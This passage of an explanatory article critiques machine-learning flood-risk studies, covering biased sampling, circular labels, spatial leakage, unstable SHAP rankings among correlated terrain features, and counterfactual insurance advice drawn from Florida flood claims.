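Test ROC-AUC was 0.796 with random points, 0.794 with the second method and 0.893 with the third. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method improves the model. But they split each dataset at random into training and test points, so the test points were chosen by the same rule as the training points. Dry places far from any recorded flood are easier to recognise, so at least part of the gain could come from an easier test. Scoring all three models on the same test points would separate the two explanations.

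### Floods recorded near people and roads

The flooded points can be unrepresentative too. Zhou and colleagues identified 200 flooded locations using 3,835 social media posts and news reports from six days in April 2024. Brightness at night, the share of paved surface and population density had the highest SHAP values, while rainfall was among the weakest features.

Paved ground sheds more water, but brightly lit, crowded districts also have more people to post about a flooded street. Zhou and colleagues warn about this reporting bias and say they did not check their results against satellite or hydrological data. Their sampling method may strengthen the pattern because it favors dry points far from any flood report. The reports came mainly from the south and southwest of Guangzhou, so this method would tend to select darker, less crowded areas.

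Distance to roads is harder to interpret. *Integrating machine learning and geospatial data analysis for comprehensive flood hazard assessment* (Singha, Rana and colleagues, 2024) covers the area around Arambag in the Indian state of West Bengal. Distance to a road ranked third of 15 features, with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.04, behind elevation (0.12) and rainfall (0.08). The model predicted a higher chance of flooding for places nearer to roads.

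Singha and colleagues took their 7,000 points from satellite radar, a global flood database and a field survey, but they don't say how many came from each. The survey could favour places near roads if people recorded floods where they could drive. Satellite coverage doesn't depend on road access. Radar may even under-record floods near roads, because it often misses water between buildings, and buildings tend to stand near roads.

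Their own linear regression gives the opposite direction from SHAP for road distance. After adjusting for the other features, it associates each extra kilometre from a road with an increase of 0.086 in the flood score, which is 0 for dry points and 1 for flooded ones. The other features explain only 18% of the variation in road distance, so correlation with them does not obviously explain the disagreement. The relationship could be curved, with more recorded floods beside roads and in remote fields than in between. Plotting predicted risk against road distance and retraining the model without the survey points would both help clarify this.

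*A novel GIS-based ensemble technique for flood susceptibility mapping* found that, in Brisbane, Australia, leaving out slope cut the model's ROC-AUC by about 8 percentage points, while leaving out distance to a road cut it by about 0.2 points. The high rank of road distance in Arambag may therefore depend on local roads or local records, and it is weak evidence that roads cause flooding.

### A label built from one of the features

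A feature can also rank first because researchers used it to define the label. Buasri, Littidej and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Geospatial Analytics for Maladaptation Hotspot Detection*, looked for places in northeastern Thailand where the population grew despite repeated flooding. They divided the area into 1,159 squares of about one square kilometre and labelled 52 of them "hotspots". Each hotspot flooded in at least two of the years 2018, 2021 and 2022, and its population grew by more than 5% from 2021 to 2024 but not from 2018 to 2021.

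A random forest trained to predict hotspots from flood frequency and four terrain features had a ROC-AUC of 0.985, and flood frequency accounted for 69% of the impurity importance. But flood frequency is also half of the definition of a hotspot, because a square must have flooded at least twice to be one.

The published counts show how much this alone achieves. Suppose a model gives the same high score to all 190 repeatedly flooded squares and the same low score to the rest. Of the 1,107 squares that are not hotspots, 969 would rank below every hotspot and 138 would tie with them. Counting each tie as half, the ROC-AUC would be

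(969 + 0.5 × 138) / 1,107 = 0.94

Most of the model's apparent skill therefore comes from relearning the definition of a hotspot. In one test, it found 12 of 14 hotspots but wrongly flagged ten other squares, each of which had flooded in all three years but did not meet the growth condition.

Flood frequency is much less closely related to the other half of the definition, the late growth pattern. This pattern occurred in 27% of repeatedly flooded squares and 33% of the others, so the 69% does not mean that repeated flooding attracts settlers.

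Buasri and colleagues acknowledged the circularity and retrained the model without flood frequency. ROC-AUC fell to 0.721, and elevation became the leading feature, with 41% of the importance. This check is useful, but it leaves the label unchanged, so elevation can still score well by predicting which squares flood, even if it doesn't help predict where people move.

Buasri and colleagues could study growth by training a model only on the 190 repeatedly flooded squares, which all already meet the flooding condition. The sample would be small, but their data and code are public, so other researchers could try it. The result matters because Buasri and colleagues suggest that zoning rules could use the model's thresholds, such as an elevation below 145 metres.

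Circularity can be partial and harder to see. In FloodGenome, for example, the number of damaged buildings helps define the risk levels, and building area is one of the features. Readers can find such overlaps by writing out how the researchers calculated the label and checking the calculation for any feature or closely related variable.

### Test points beside training points

Two points 50 metres apart usually have nearly the same elevation, rainfall and distance to a river, and they often flood together. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model can predict the second correctly by repeating the first point's label. This is called spatial leakage. Sharma and Sharma, citing earlier research, say that splitting the data randomly inflates ROC-AUC by 5% to 15%. In Basilicata, testing on separate blocks of land cut the score by about a third.

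Leakage also rewards features that identify a location, as rainfall may have done in Basilicata and average rainfall may have done in Arambag. Singha and colleagues took the Arambag values from a dataset with cells about 4.6 kilometres wide, so roughly 50 cells cover their study area. They smoothed these values into a map that runs from about 99 mm upstream to 112 mm downstream. A 12% difference in long-term average rainfall is unlikely to explain why one village flooded and another stayed dry, but a village's rainfall value does indicate roughly how far downstream it lies.

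A random forest can combine a few such features to pick out a small patch of the map and learn that most recorded points there flooded. If test points fall in the same patch, this improves the accuracy score. The features then have high SHAP values and the test appears to support them, even if the pattern would fail in the next valley.

Keeping whole areas out of training reduces leakage from the training data into the test. Sharma and Sharma trained on four river basins and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each basin. Zhou and colleagues resampled their training data in blocks two kilometres wide but chose their final test points at random, so leakage could still have inflated their reported accuracy.

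A model that scores lower on separate areas may rely on location, but the lower score doesn't correct the explanation. The model's SHAP values for a given house and comparison group are the same whichever test the researcher uses. Permutation importance can help because it depends on the test data. If shuffling rainfall greatly reduces accuracy near the training points but hardly affects it in a new basin, the model was probably using rainfall mainly as a proxy for location.

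### How far do the rankings move?

Some studies show feature rankings changing with the data, though few isolate the effect of sampling. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (2026) reports SHAP rankings for flood models in different zones of Nepal. Elevation ranked first in one zone, slope in another and land cover in two more. A measure of built-up land reached the top five only in the zone where slope ranked first. Some of these changes could reflect real differences in how floods happen in each zone, as well as differences in which points the models were trained on.

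Repeating the random draw within one study area is a more controlled test. In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Havakhor compared impurity importance, permutation importance and SHAP across fifteen floods on different kinds of land, repeating every experiment with ten random seeds and training samples. The repeats show how much a ranking depends on chance, but they can't reveal a bias in the sampling rule, because a rule that oversamples high ground will do so in all ten samples.

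To measure that bias, researchers would need to keep the flooded points fixed, change the rule for choosing dry points, and publish the ranking each time. Zhou and colleagues came close by building a model for each of their three sampling methods, but they published a SHAP ranking for only one. Rankings for the other two would show whether night-time brightness still comes first when the dry points include more of the city.

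## Why can two equally accurate models give different explanations?

Feature rankings can change even when the training records stay the same. Elevation, HAND, slope and distance to water share so much information that a model relying on one can often predict as accurately as a model relying on another. The algorithm, or just the random numbers used in training, may determine which one a model relies on most.

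### Overlapping terrain features

In a flat coastal town where every stream lies about a metre above sea level, height above nearest drainage (HAND) is roughly elevation minus one metre, so a model could swap one for the other without losing accuracy. They aren't interchangeable in the mountains, where a creek bank can have an elevation of 2,000 metres and a HAND near zero. Slope and distance to water are correlated with both, because valley floors tend to be low, flat and close to a river.

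Some terrain features also overlap by definition. Asrade, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *Flood susceptibility assessment using three machine learning techniques*, trained models on eleven features of the Choke watershed in the Ethiopian highlands. Elevation was one of the features, and they calculated six others from the same elevation map. Two of those six combine the local slope angle β with A, the area of land that drains through a point:

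wetness index = ln(A / tan β)

stream power index = A × tan β

Subtracting the wetness index from the logarithm of the stream power index leaves 2 ln(tan β). A model with these two features therefore has the slope, even without slope as a separate feature.

Asrade and colleagues checked for overlap between features with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that a linear regression on the other features explains. The highest value was 2.67, for elevation, far below the usual limit of 10, so they concluded that the features were free from multicollinearity (strong overlap between inputs). But at 2.67, the other features still explain about 63% of the variation in elevation, and the limit of 10 would allow 90%. The check also covers only linear relations, so it can miss the logarithmic one above.

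### First-mover bias

When two features overlap, gradient boosting can pick one by chance and give it much more credit than the other. Suppose a model predicts flood damage for 100 houses from two yes-or-no features, low elevation and low HAND. Forty-five houses have both, 45 have neither, five have only low elevation and five have only low HAND. Each feature adds 0.20 to a house's damage ratio. The two features predict damage equally well, so chance decides which one the first tree uses.

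Suppose the first tree uses elevation. Houses at low elevation have an average damage ratio of 0.38 and the rest average 0.02, a difference of 0.36. This is more than 0.20 because most houses at low elevation also have low HAND, so the split on elevation captures most of HAND's effect too. The second tree fits what is left, and the remaining difference between houses with low and high HAND is only 0.072. If the model stops after these two trees, the average absolute SHAP value is 0.18 for elevation and 0.036 for HAND. If the first tree had used HAND instead, the two values would swap and the model would be exactly as accurate.

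Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that later trees keep favouring whichever feature was used first. The example doesn't support this claim. Boosting software usually applies only a fraction of each tree's correction, such as a tenth. After such a step, HAND would explain slightly more of the remaining error than elevation, so the next tree would use HAND and the credit would gradually even out between them.

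Their evidence for a lasting bias comes from experiments on simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the leading feature's share of its group's credit grew. The share stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

A single model of about 15,000 trees also had the least repeatable feature rankings of any method tested, even when the features were uncorrelated and so shared no signal. With correlated features, its prediction errors were about 20% larger than those of an ordinary tuned model, so overfitting may explain part of the result.

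The bias also seems smaller than theory predicts. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) calculates that under idealised conditions the first feature should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times. In the paper's counts of how often real boosted models split on each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

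In a random forest, each tree is trained independently, not on the errors left by earlier trees. In the example, about half the trees would start with elevation and half with HAND, so averaging them would give each feature a SHAP value of about 0.11. The random draw of features at each split also helps spread the attribution across both features, because HAND is sometimes available when elevation is not.

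This sharing makes rankings more repeatable, but it has drawbacks. In a dataset of Californian house values, Caraker and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.998 between repeated random forests, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.969 between tuned boosted models. However, the forests' prediction errors were about 13% larger. A forest can also credit features that have no effect of their own. If only HAND affected damage, some trees would still split on elevation when HAND was unavailable, and elevation would get credit for HAND's effect.

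### Faithful, stable and complete

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- **Complete:** it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

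To prove this, suppose training can produce one model that relies more on elevation and another that relies more on slope. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say elevation. If the ranking is stable, elevation also comes first for the second model. But a faithful ranking for the second model must put slope first, which is a contradiction.

This reasoning applies to any importance score, so switching from marginal to conditional SHAP, or replacing SHAP with another importance score, doesn't avoid the problem when both kinds of model exist. Caraker and colleagues found that in a dataset of breast tumours, 41% of feature pairs had an unstable order under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance.

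The proof depends on the assumption that training can produce both models. Caraker and colleagues show that it can when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the model's expected accuracy unchanged. Real terrain features are rarely that similar. If one is more useful than the other, the chance that a newly trained model reverses their usual order is approximately

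reversal rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the average gap between the two features' importance across many trained models, σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rate is 50% if the features are equally important on average, and about 2% if the average gap is twice the standard deviation.

High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In the tumour data, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 had a reversal rate of 48%, while a pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a rate of 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

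The theorem also allows an insurer to give a faithful and complete account of the particular model it used to price a policy, as long as nobody expects next year's retrained model to have the same ranking. Differences in ranking between models could matter to customers. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated income features, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision.

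### The survey of 77 datasets

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. Because one unstable pair far down the ranking was enough, the models may still have agreed on the top feature in many of these datasets.

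The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones. Flood models often have fewer than 20 features. FloodGenome has ten and the Basilicata model has 17. Larger datasets also have more pairs, so there are more chances for one to fail.

The true share of unstable datasets could be above or below 68%. Caraker and colleagues call this figure a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models can miss a pair that is only slightly unstable, but chance can also make a fairly stable pair fail. A pair with a true reversal rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of failing. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and their results were independent, at least one would fail about 90% of the time.

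### Slope or elevation in the Choke watershed

Asrade and colleagues built three flood models from 420 points, half of them flooded, and kept 30% of the points for testing. The random forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.96, while gradient boosting and XGBoost both had 0.97. With only 126 test points, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.035, so the three models are about equally accurate.

The models' SHAP rankings differ in which feature comes first. In the random forest, slope came first with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.161, followed by elevation with 0.151. In both boosted models, elevation came first, with 0.159 in gradient boosting and 0.150 in XGBoost, and slope came second.

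Asrade and colleagues see the broad agreement between the models as evidence that the ranking is reliable. But they report only one set of SHAP values per model and no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the values vary by chance. Suppose the forest's gap of 0.010 is the true average. If the gap varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.003, elevation would be very unlikely to rank first. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would rank first in about 16% of forests, and with 0.03, in about 37%.

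The study therefore supports the conclusion that all three models rely heavily on slope and elevation, but it can't show that random forests favour slope while boosted models favour elevation. Training each model at least 20 times with different seeds and training samples would show whether that difference persists.

In *Cross-Biome Stability of Feature Importance Rankings in Random Forest-Based SAR Flood Mapping*, Havakhor repeated each experiment ten times. The models used nine features from radar images, plus slope, height above nearest drainage (HAND), distance to water and land cover. Impurity importance, permutation importance and SHAP ranked the same feature first within each of five biomes, which included desert and tropical forest, but they ranked correlated features and those in the middle of the list differently.

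This suggests that readers can trust a clear top-ranked feature more than the order of the features below it. However, all of Havakhor's models were random forests, which tend to give more repeatable rankings than boosted models. They also mapped water that was already on the ground, so the radar images showed much of the flooding directly. A boosted model of insurance claims may have no feature that ranks so clearly above the rest.

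### Averaging over many models

If chance decides which of two features a model favours, averaging over many models should cancel much of that chance. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* proposes a method for this called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree may use only 10% to 50% of the features, so different models have to rely on different members of a correlated group.
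2. Keep the models whose accuracy is close to the best.
3. Choose up to 30 that differ most in the features they use.
4. Average their SHAP values for each record and feature.
5. Flag any feature whose SHAP values vary widely between models relative to its importance.

Caraker and colleagues compared DASH with a single tuned model and with a simpler average over 30 models that differed only in random seed. They ran each method 50 times and averaged the rank correlations between the resulting rankings.

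| Data | One tuned model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconducting materials | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Californian house values | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

In the linear simulation, the simple average was as stable as DASH, so training the models independently seems to matter more than selecting them carefully. DASH did better in the nonlinear simulation, which is probably closer to flood damage, where a few centimetres of water can determine whether a floor gets wet. On the house values, the only property data in the comparison, the explanations were already fairly stable without DASH.

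DASH's explanations also scored higher for accuracy than the single model's when the features were strongly correlated. But Caraker and colleagues defined the correct explanation as an equal split of credit within each correlated group, which DASH tends to produce. They acknowledge this and say other ways of dividing the credit are valid.

The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for reducing the reversal rate of the averaged ranking to 5%:

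number of models = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For the forest in the Choke watershed, a gap of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.03 would require about 25 models. The two closely matched measures of tumour size would need about 120, and averages of 25 models still reversed their order 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with averages of 50 models, but they trained only 50, so every average probably contained the same models.

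One recommendation is to treat two features as tied if the average gap in their importance across models is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even when the gap is distinguishable, a single model can rank the two features in the opposite order. With 25 models, an average gap of 0.4 standard deviations is enough to pass the test, but about 35% of individual models would still reverse the order. The test applies to the average across models, so an insurer that runs only one model can't assume that its ranking matches.

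### Stable rankings can still be wrong about floods

Averaging removes much of the variation that comes from training, but less of what comes from the data. Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven training seeds and measured how much feature importance varied. Compared with a single tuned model, DASH reduced the variation due to seeds by 86% and the variation due to data by 31%. A flood study that averages 200 models trained on one storm could therefore get a very consistent feature ranking that changes when researchers add a second storm.

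A bias that all the models share does not cancel. Asrade and colleagues removed land steeper than 5% from their satellite flood maps. They also chose the non-flooded points from higher, well-drained ground and confirmed the choice with slope and elevation data. Excluding steep land is a reasonable way to remove false detections, because steep ground rarely holds standing water. But together the two rules make flooded points flatter and lower than dry ones, whatever happened in the floods.

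Some of the importance of slope and elevation is surely real, since water collects on low, flat ground. But even if the models had mainly learned the sampling rules, DASH would probably rank the same two features at the top, with too little variation for a reader to notice the problem. Retraining with dry points that match the flooded ones in slope and elevation would show how well the remaining features predict flooding when the models can't rely on those rules.

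### Groups and broad patterns

The importance ranking of similar features can vary between models even when the ranking of groups of features is stable. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, Caraker and colleagues found that features from the same group swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, while features from different groups did so in less than 2%. They suggest reporting the total importance of each correlated group and stating that the order within it is unreliable. For the Choke watershed, researchers might report that slope and elevation together contribute most to the predictions, but that their order is unknown.

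To measure the importance of a group of features, the analyst should add their SHAP values at each location, then average the absolute values of those sums across locations. If elevation contributes +0.10 at one location and slope contributes −0.04, the group contributes 0.06. Taking the absolute values before adding would count this location as 0.14 and exaggerate the group's importance.

Features are harder to group in real landscapes than in the simulation, where features in different groups were unrelated. Rainfall often increases with elevation, for instance, so an analyst has to decide whether to group it with the terrain features, and the group totals depend on that choice.

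Group totals show a planner whether terrain matters more to a model than building age, but they don't help in choosing between a rule based on minimum elevation and one based on minimum HAND. In hilly country, the two rules would restrict different houses. Choosing between them requires evidence from places where one measure is high and the other low, such as creek banks in high valleys and low plains far above the nearest stream. If the creek banks flood more often than the plains, HAND is the better basis for the rule.

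## Can an explanation tell an owner what to change?

An owner can't move a house away from a stream, but can carry belongings upstairs or have the floor raised. SHAP values don't show how much either step would help. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Agathe Fernandes Machado and Fei Huang use counterfactual searches to turn a model's predictions into advice for policyholders. Some of the advice is sensible, but one recommendation is to turn a crawlspace into a finished basement, which would put living space below ground, where it is more likely to flood.

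### A model of Florida claims

Fernandes Machado and Huang used 57,832 NFIP claims, all with positive losses, from three Florida flood events in 2023 and 2024. They trained an XGBoost model to predict the loss ratio from eleven features. The model's typical error on test claims was 0.195, which is large compared with an average prediction of about 0.32.

An owner can change three of the features: whether the building is elevated, what kind of basement or other space lies under the main floor, and where the belongings are. Seven others, including building age and flood zone, are fixed. The last feature is the cause of damage, which nobody knows until a flood happens, so an insurer couldn't use it to set a premium. The model has no feature for water depth, although FEMA's *FIMA NFIP Redacted Claims*, the public source of the data, includes one.

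The study requires a recommendation to be valid, actionable and reliable. A recommendation is valid if the model's new prediction meets the target, and actionable if it changes only what the owner can change. It is reliable if actual losses at houses like the recommended one are also likely to meet the target. Fernandes Machado and Huang adapted four search methods (WhatIf, NICE, MOC and DiCE) to meet the first two requirements and added a check based on conformal prediction for the third.

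### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on known cases to put a range around each new prediction. Fernandes Machado and Huang kept 30% of the claims, about 17,350, out of training for this purpose. For each of these claims, they divided the model's actual error by the error they expected for that kind of house. They then found the number q that 80% of the results did not exceed. The top of the range for a new house is

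upper bound = prediction + q × expected error

Suppose the prediction is 0.31, the expected error is 0.20 and q is 1.25. Multiplying the expected error by q gives 0.25, so the range runs from 0.06 to 0.56. If a lower bound would be negative, it is set to zero. Ranges calculated this way should contain the actual loss ratio for about 80% of new claims from the same population.

A recommendation passes the check if its upper bound is no higher than the target. Fernandes Machado and Huang prove that at most 20% of all houses can both pass and have an actual loss above the target. That is a weaker promise than it may seem, because few houses may pass:

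share of passing houses that meet the target ≥ 1 − 0.20 / share of all houses that pass

If half of all houses pass, at least 60% of those meet the target. If a fifth or fewer pass, the formula gives no guarantee. The proof also assumes a house drawn at random from the population, whereas a counterfactual search looks for low predictions. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge this and describe the check as a way to screen out uncertain advice, not to certify a particular recommendation.

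In the Florida data, the check was impossible to satisfy even with 80% ranges. The paper therefore used a softer rule that favours the recommendations with the lowest upper bounds, but the proof does not cover this rule.

The strict check did work on a synthetic dataset of car insurance policies, where the model predicted how often drivers claim. But in a test on 1,000 drivers, the share of recommendations that passed ranged from only 0.2% for MOC to 3.8% for NICE. Those that passed changed an average of 2.7 of the three changeable features, compared with 1.4 without the check.

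### Moving belongings upstairs

The first policyholder's house has no basement, is not elevated, and has belongings only on the lowest floor. Its predicted loss ratio is 0.46, higher than about 95% of the predictions in the test data. The target was a 10% reduction, to about 0.41. Fernandes Machado and Huang list four possible changes, all found by WhatIf:

| Change | Predicted loss ratio | 80% upper bound |
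|---|---|---|
| Elevate the building | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Move some belongings to higher floors | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Do both | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Elevate and add a finished basement | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Moving some belongings upstairs cuts the prediction by a third, but the new prediction's upper bound of 0.56 is higher than the original prediction of 0.46. Fernandes Machado and Huang conclude that the reduction may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than a real change in risk.

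However, the original house also has an upper bound, which they don't report, and comparing the two bounds would be fairer. They do report both bounds for one of the drivers. Avoiding harsh acceleration lowered that driver's predicted claim rate from 22% to 18% and the upper bound from 39% to 35%, so both fell by four percentage points.

The bound also measures how much individual losses vary, which is different from how accurately the model estimates the effect of a change. Suppose moving belongings upstairs reduced the loss ratio of every house by exactly 0.15. The range around each prediction would still be wide, because some houses would get a few centimetres of water and others two metres. The width of the range therefore doesn't show whether the benefit is real.

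The soft rule adds little to the predictions. In all eight examples the study gives for its two flood policyholders, the upper bound is 0.21 to 0.26 above the prediction. Ranking each policyholder's options by upper bound gives the same order as ranking by prediction. Fernandes Machado and Huang point out that the options chosen for reliability also have larger predicted reductions, but a rule that favours low bounds will tend to select low predictions when the margins are so similar.

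The search also ignores cost. It measures closeness with the Gower distance, which counts any change of category equally, so moving a television upstairs counts as much as raising the house. Fernandes Machado and Huang suggest weighting changes by cost in future. They also warn that advice such as elevating a building is less useful to owners who can't afford it, even if the prediction is just as sound.

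### SHAP, LIME and the crawlspace

The second policyholder's house has a crawlspace, is not elevated, and also has belongings only on the lowest floor. Its predicted loss ratio is 0.40. Fernandes Machado and Huang explain this prediction with both SHAP and LIME, and the results for the crawlspace seem to conflict.

Both explanations treat each type of basement as a separate yes-or-no feature. SHAP gives +0.018 to "crawlspace" and −0.041 to "no basement", a category this house is not in. Both values come from the same fact about the house, so the relevant figure is their sum, about −0.022. The published table shows only the ten largest values, but the missing basement categories are too small to make the sum positive. LIME gives the crawlspace +0.19, almost half of the prediction.

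The two methods measure the crawlspace against different alternatives, and the model's own predictions show why that matters. These are for an elevated version of the same house, with belongings on the lowest floor:

| Space under the main floor | Predicted loss ratio | 80% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No basement | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Crawlspace | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Finished basement | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The crawlspace lowers the prediction by 0.07 compared with no basement, but raises it by 0.10 compared with a finished basement. SHAP gives the crawlspace a negative value if most of the houses in its baseline have no basement, which is likely in Florida. LIME compares the crawlspace with the other categories that appear in its altered versions of the house, so its value for the crawlspace can be positive if enough of those versions have finished basements.

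Different reference points can therefore explain the opposite signs, but probably not the size of LIME's weight, 0.19. The largest increase in the table is 0.10. For the house without elevation, replacing the crawlspace with a finished basement and moving some belongings upstairs lowers the prediction by 0.17, still less than LIME's weight. The study gives no predictions for unfinished basements or subgrade crawlspaces, so a larger gap is possible.

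The way LIME alters houses may also be a cause. If it changed the yes-or-no features for basement type independently, some altered houses would have two basement types, and others would fit no category, not even "no basement". The model would still return predictions for these impossible houses, and those predictions would affect LIME's regression. Rerunning LIME with basement type as a single feature would test this.

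Neither explanation works as advice. An owner who relied on LIME might fill in the crawlspace, but for the elevated version of the house this would raise the prediction from 0.27 to 0.34. An owner who relied on SHAP might do nothing, because the listed values for the three changeable features add up to about −0.002, yet the counterfactual search found changes that lower the prediction by up to 0.23. Six of the ten entries in each table are about things the owner can't change or can't know in advance, such as the building's age or the cause of damage.

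### The finished-basement recommendation

For the second policyholder, elevating the building alone would lower the prediction to 0.27, below the target of 0.36. Under the soft rule, the search instead returned two options that both include a finished basement. One adds moving some belongings upstairs, for a prediction of 0.23, and the other adds elevating the building, for 0.17. Fernandes Machado and Huang describe the first as renovating the crawlspace into a finished basement.

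The records may not describe finished basements. In FEMA's file, code 1 means "Finished Basement/Enclosure", so it also covers walled-in space beneath a raised house. FEMA defines an elevated building as one without a basement, so an elevated house with code 1 should have an enclosure. In practice the categories can overlap. In one appeal decision, FEMA (2022) describes a house as an "elevated dwelling with a basement".

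The location of belongings raises a similar problem. FEMA's code for belongings on the lowest floor only is meant for buildings without a basement, enclosure or crawlspace, but the second policyholder has a crawlspace and belongings on the lowest floor only. Unless Fernandes Machado and Huang regrouped the codes, this record and others like it contain a contradiction. Because WhatIf draws on real records, coding errors can end up in its advice.

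Even if the codes are right, training the model only on claims could make basements look safer than they are. Fernandes Machado and Huang don't propose or test this explanation, so it is only a hypothesis.

First, basements may produce many small claims. Suppose 100 houses have basements and 100 don't. Deep water floods 20 houses in each group, and each loses 40% of its value. Shallow water reaches another 30 in each group. It runs into the basements, costing each of those houses 5% of its value, but doesn't damage the houses without basements.

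| | Claims | Average loss ratio per claim | Average loss ratio per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| With basement | 50 | 0.19 | 0.095 |
| Without basement | 20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

A model trained only on these claims would predict a loss ratio of 0.19 for houses with basements and 0.40 for the others, even though houses with basements lose more overall. An insurer has to multiply the size of a typical claim by the chance of a claim to get the expected loss. The Florida model estimates only the size, so an owner can't learn from its advice whether the premium should fall.

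Second, the NFIP covers little of what people put in a finished basement. According to FEMA's *What Does Flood Insurance Cover In A Basement?* (2021), a policy pays for cleanup and for listed items such as furnaces, water heaters and unfinished drywall. It excludes finished floors and walls, bathroom fixtures, couches and televisions. Lincoln County, Montana's *What's Covered?* explains that coverage is also limited in enclosed areas beneath elevated buildings, depending on the flood zone and construction date.

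If the recorded damage includes only covered items, an owner could lose an expensive basement renovation in a flood without raising the loss ratio. FEMA defines the damage field as damage to the property, not as the amount paid, so adjusters may include items the policy doesn't cover. Only the second part of the hypothesis depends on adjusters leaving those items out.

Researchers could test the first part by comparing claims per policy for houses with and without finished basements. They could also add water depth to the model. If the advantage of a finished basement mostly disappeared among houses with the same depth of water, small claims from shallow floods would probably explain that advantage. Researchers may need a newer version of the claims file, because FEMA planned to remove the study's version by 15 October 2026.

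### Why elevation looks weak

For the first policyholder, elevating the building lowers the prediction by only 0.08, while moving some belongings upstairs lowers it by 0.15. Fernandes Machado and Huang doubt their result because elevation seems important for flood resilience. They suggest that the model had too few elevated buildings to learn from, since these made up 14% of the training data.

But 14% of the training data is about 4,900 buildings, which should be enough to detect a large average effect. The data also leaves out houses without claims, which may matter more. Suppose half the houses in a town are elevated, and a storm brings shallow water to half of each group and deep water to the rest. In shallow water, houses at ground level lose 10% of their value and elevated houses lose nothing. In deep water, ground-level houses lose 50% and elevated houses lose 40%, so elevation cuts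 the average loss from 30% to 20%.

Among houses with claims, the average loss is still 30% at ground level, but it is 40% for elevated houses because only those in deep water file claims. A model trained on these claims without water depth would associate elevation with greater damage. With water depth as a feature, it could learn that elevation reduces the loss by 10 percentage points in deep water, but the claims would still leave out the shallow floods that don't damage elevated houses. In the Florida model, elevation lowers the predictions, so this effect may have weakened the estimated benefit without reversing it.

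Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider. Having a claim is a collider because it depends on both elevation and water depth. Looking only at houses with claims creates a false link between elevation and water depth, because an elevated house with a claim probably had deep water.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that a collider among a model's features can also reverse a SHAP value. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

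glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

If a patient has a reading of 133 after eating 120 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the meal easily explains it, but after only 20 grams, diabetes is the more likely explanation. Conditional SHAP therefore gives a large breakfast a negative value, as if it protected against diabetes. In a second simulation, it also gave high body mass index a negative value, even though body mass index on its own was associated with a higher risk.

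Martin and Haufe change how the Shapley formula treats the features that are already known. Conditional SHAP observes their values, while their version imagines setting them from outside:

importance of feature j, given S = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Y is the outcome, Xⱼ is the feature to explain, and S is the set of other known features. If someone set the glucose level directly, it would no longer carry any information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast would get a value of zero.

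This method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and assumes that no hidden variable affects several of them. An analyst also has to fit two models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical as features are added. The method wouldn't be enough to correct the Florida model, because the collider there is whether a house is included in the data. Elevated houses that stayed dry are missing from the claims file, and setting features within the file doesn't add them, so researchers would need records of insured houses without claims.

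### Changing an input and changing a house

When a counterfactual search changes "not elevated" to "elevated", it edits one entry in a record and reruns the model. The new prediction is based on losses at other houses that were already elevated. Those houses may also have stronger foundations, be in different places or belong to owners who prepare more carefully, so the change in predicted loss may not be due to elevation alone. FloodGenome's development scenario has the same weakness.

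Raising a real house changes more than its elevation. Shallow floods may no longer cause a claim, and the building may be worth more, which would change the loss ratio even if the repair bill stayed the same. The type of damage may also change, but Fernandes Machado and Huang kept the cause of damage fixed in their search, which they note could overstate or understate the benefit of elevation. They also say the advice assumes a causal link that their method does not verify.

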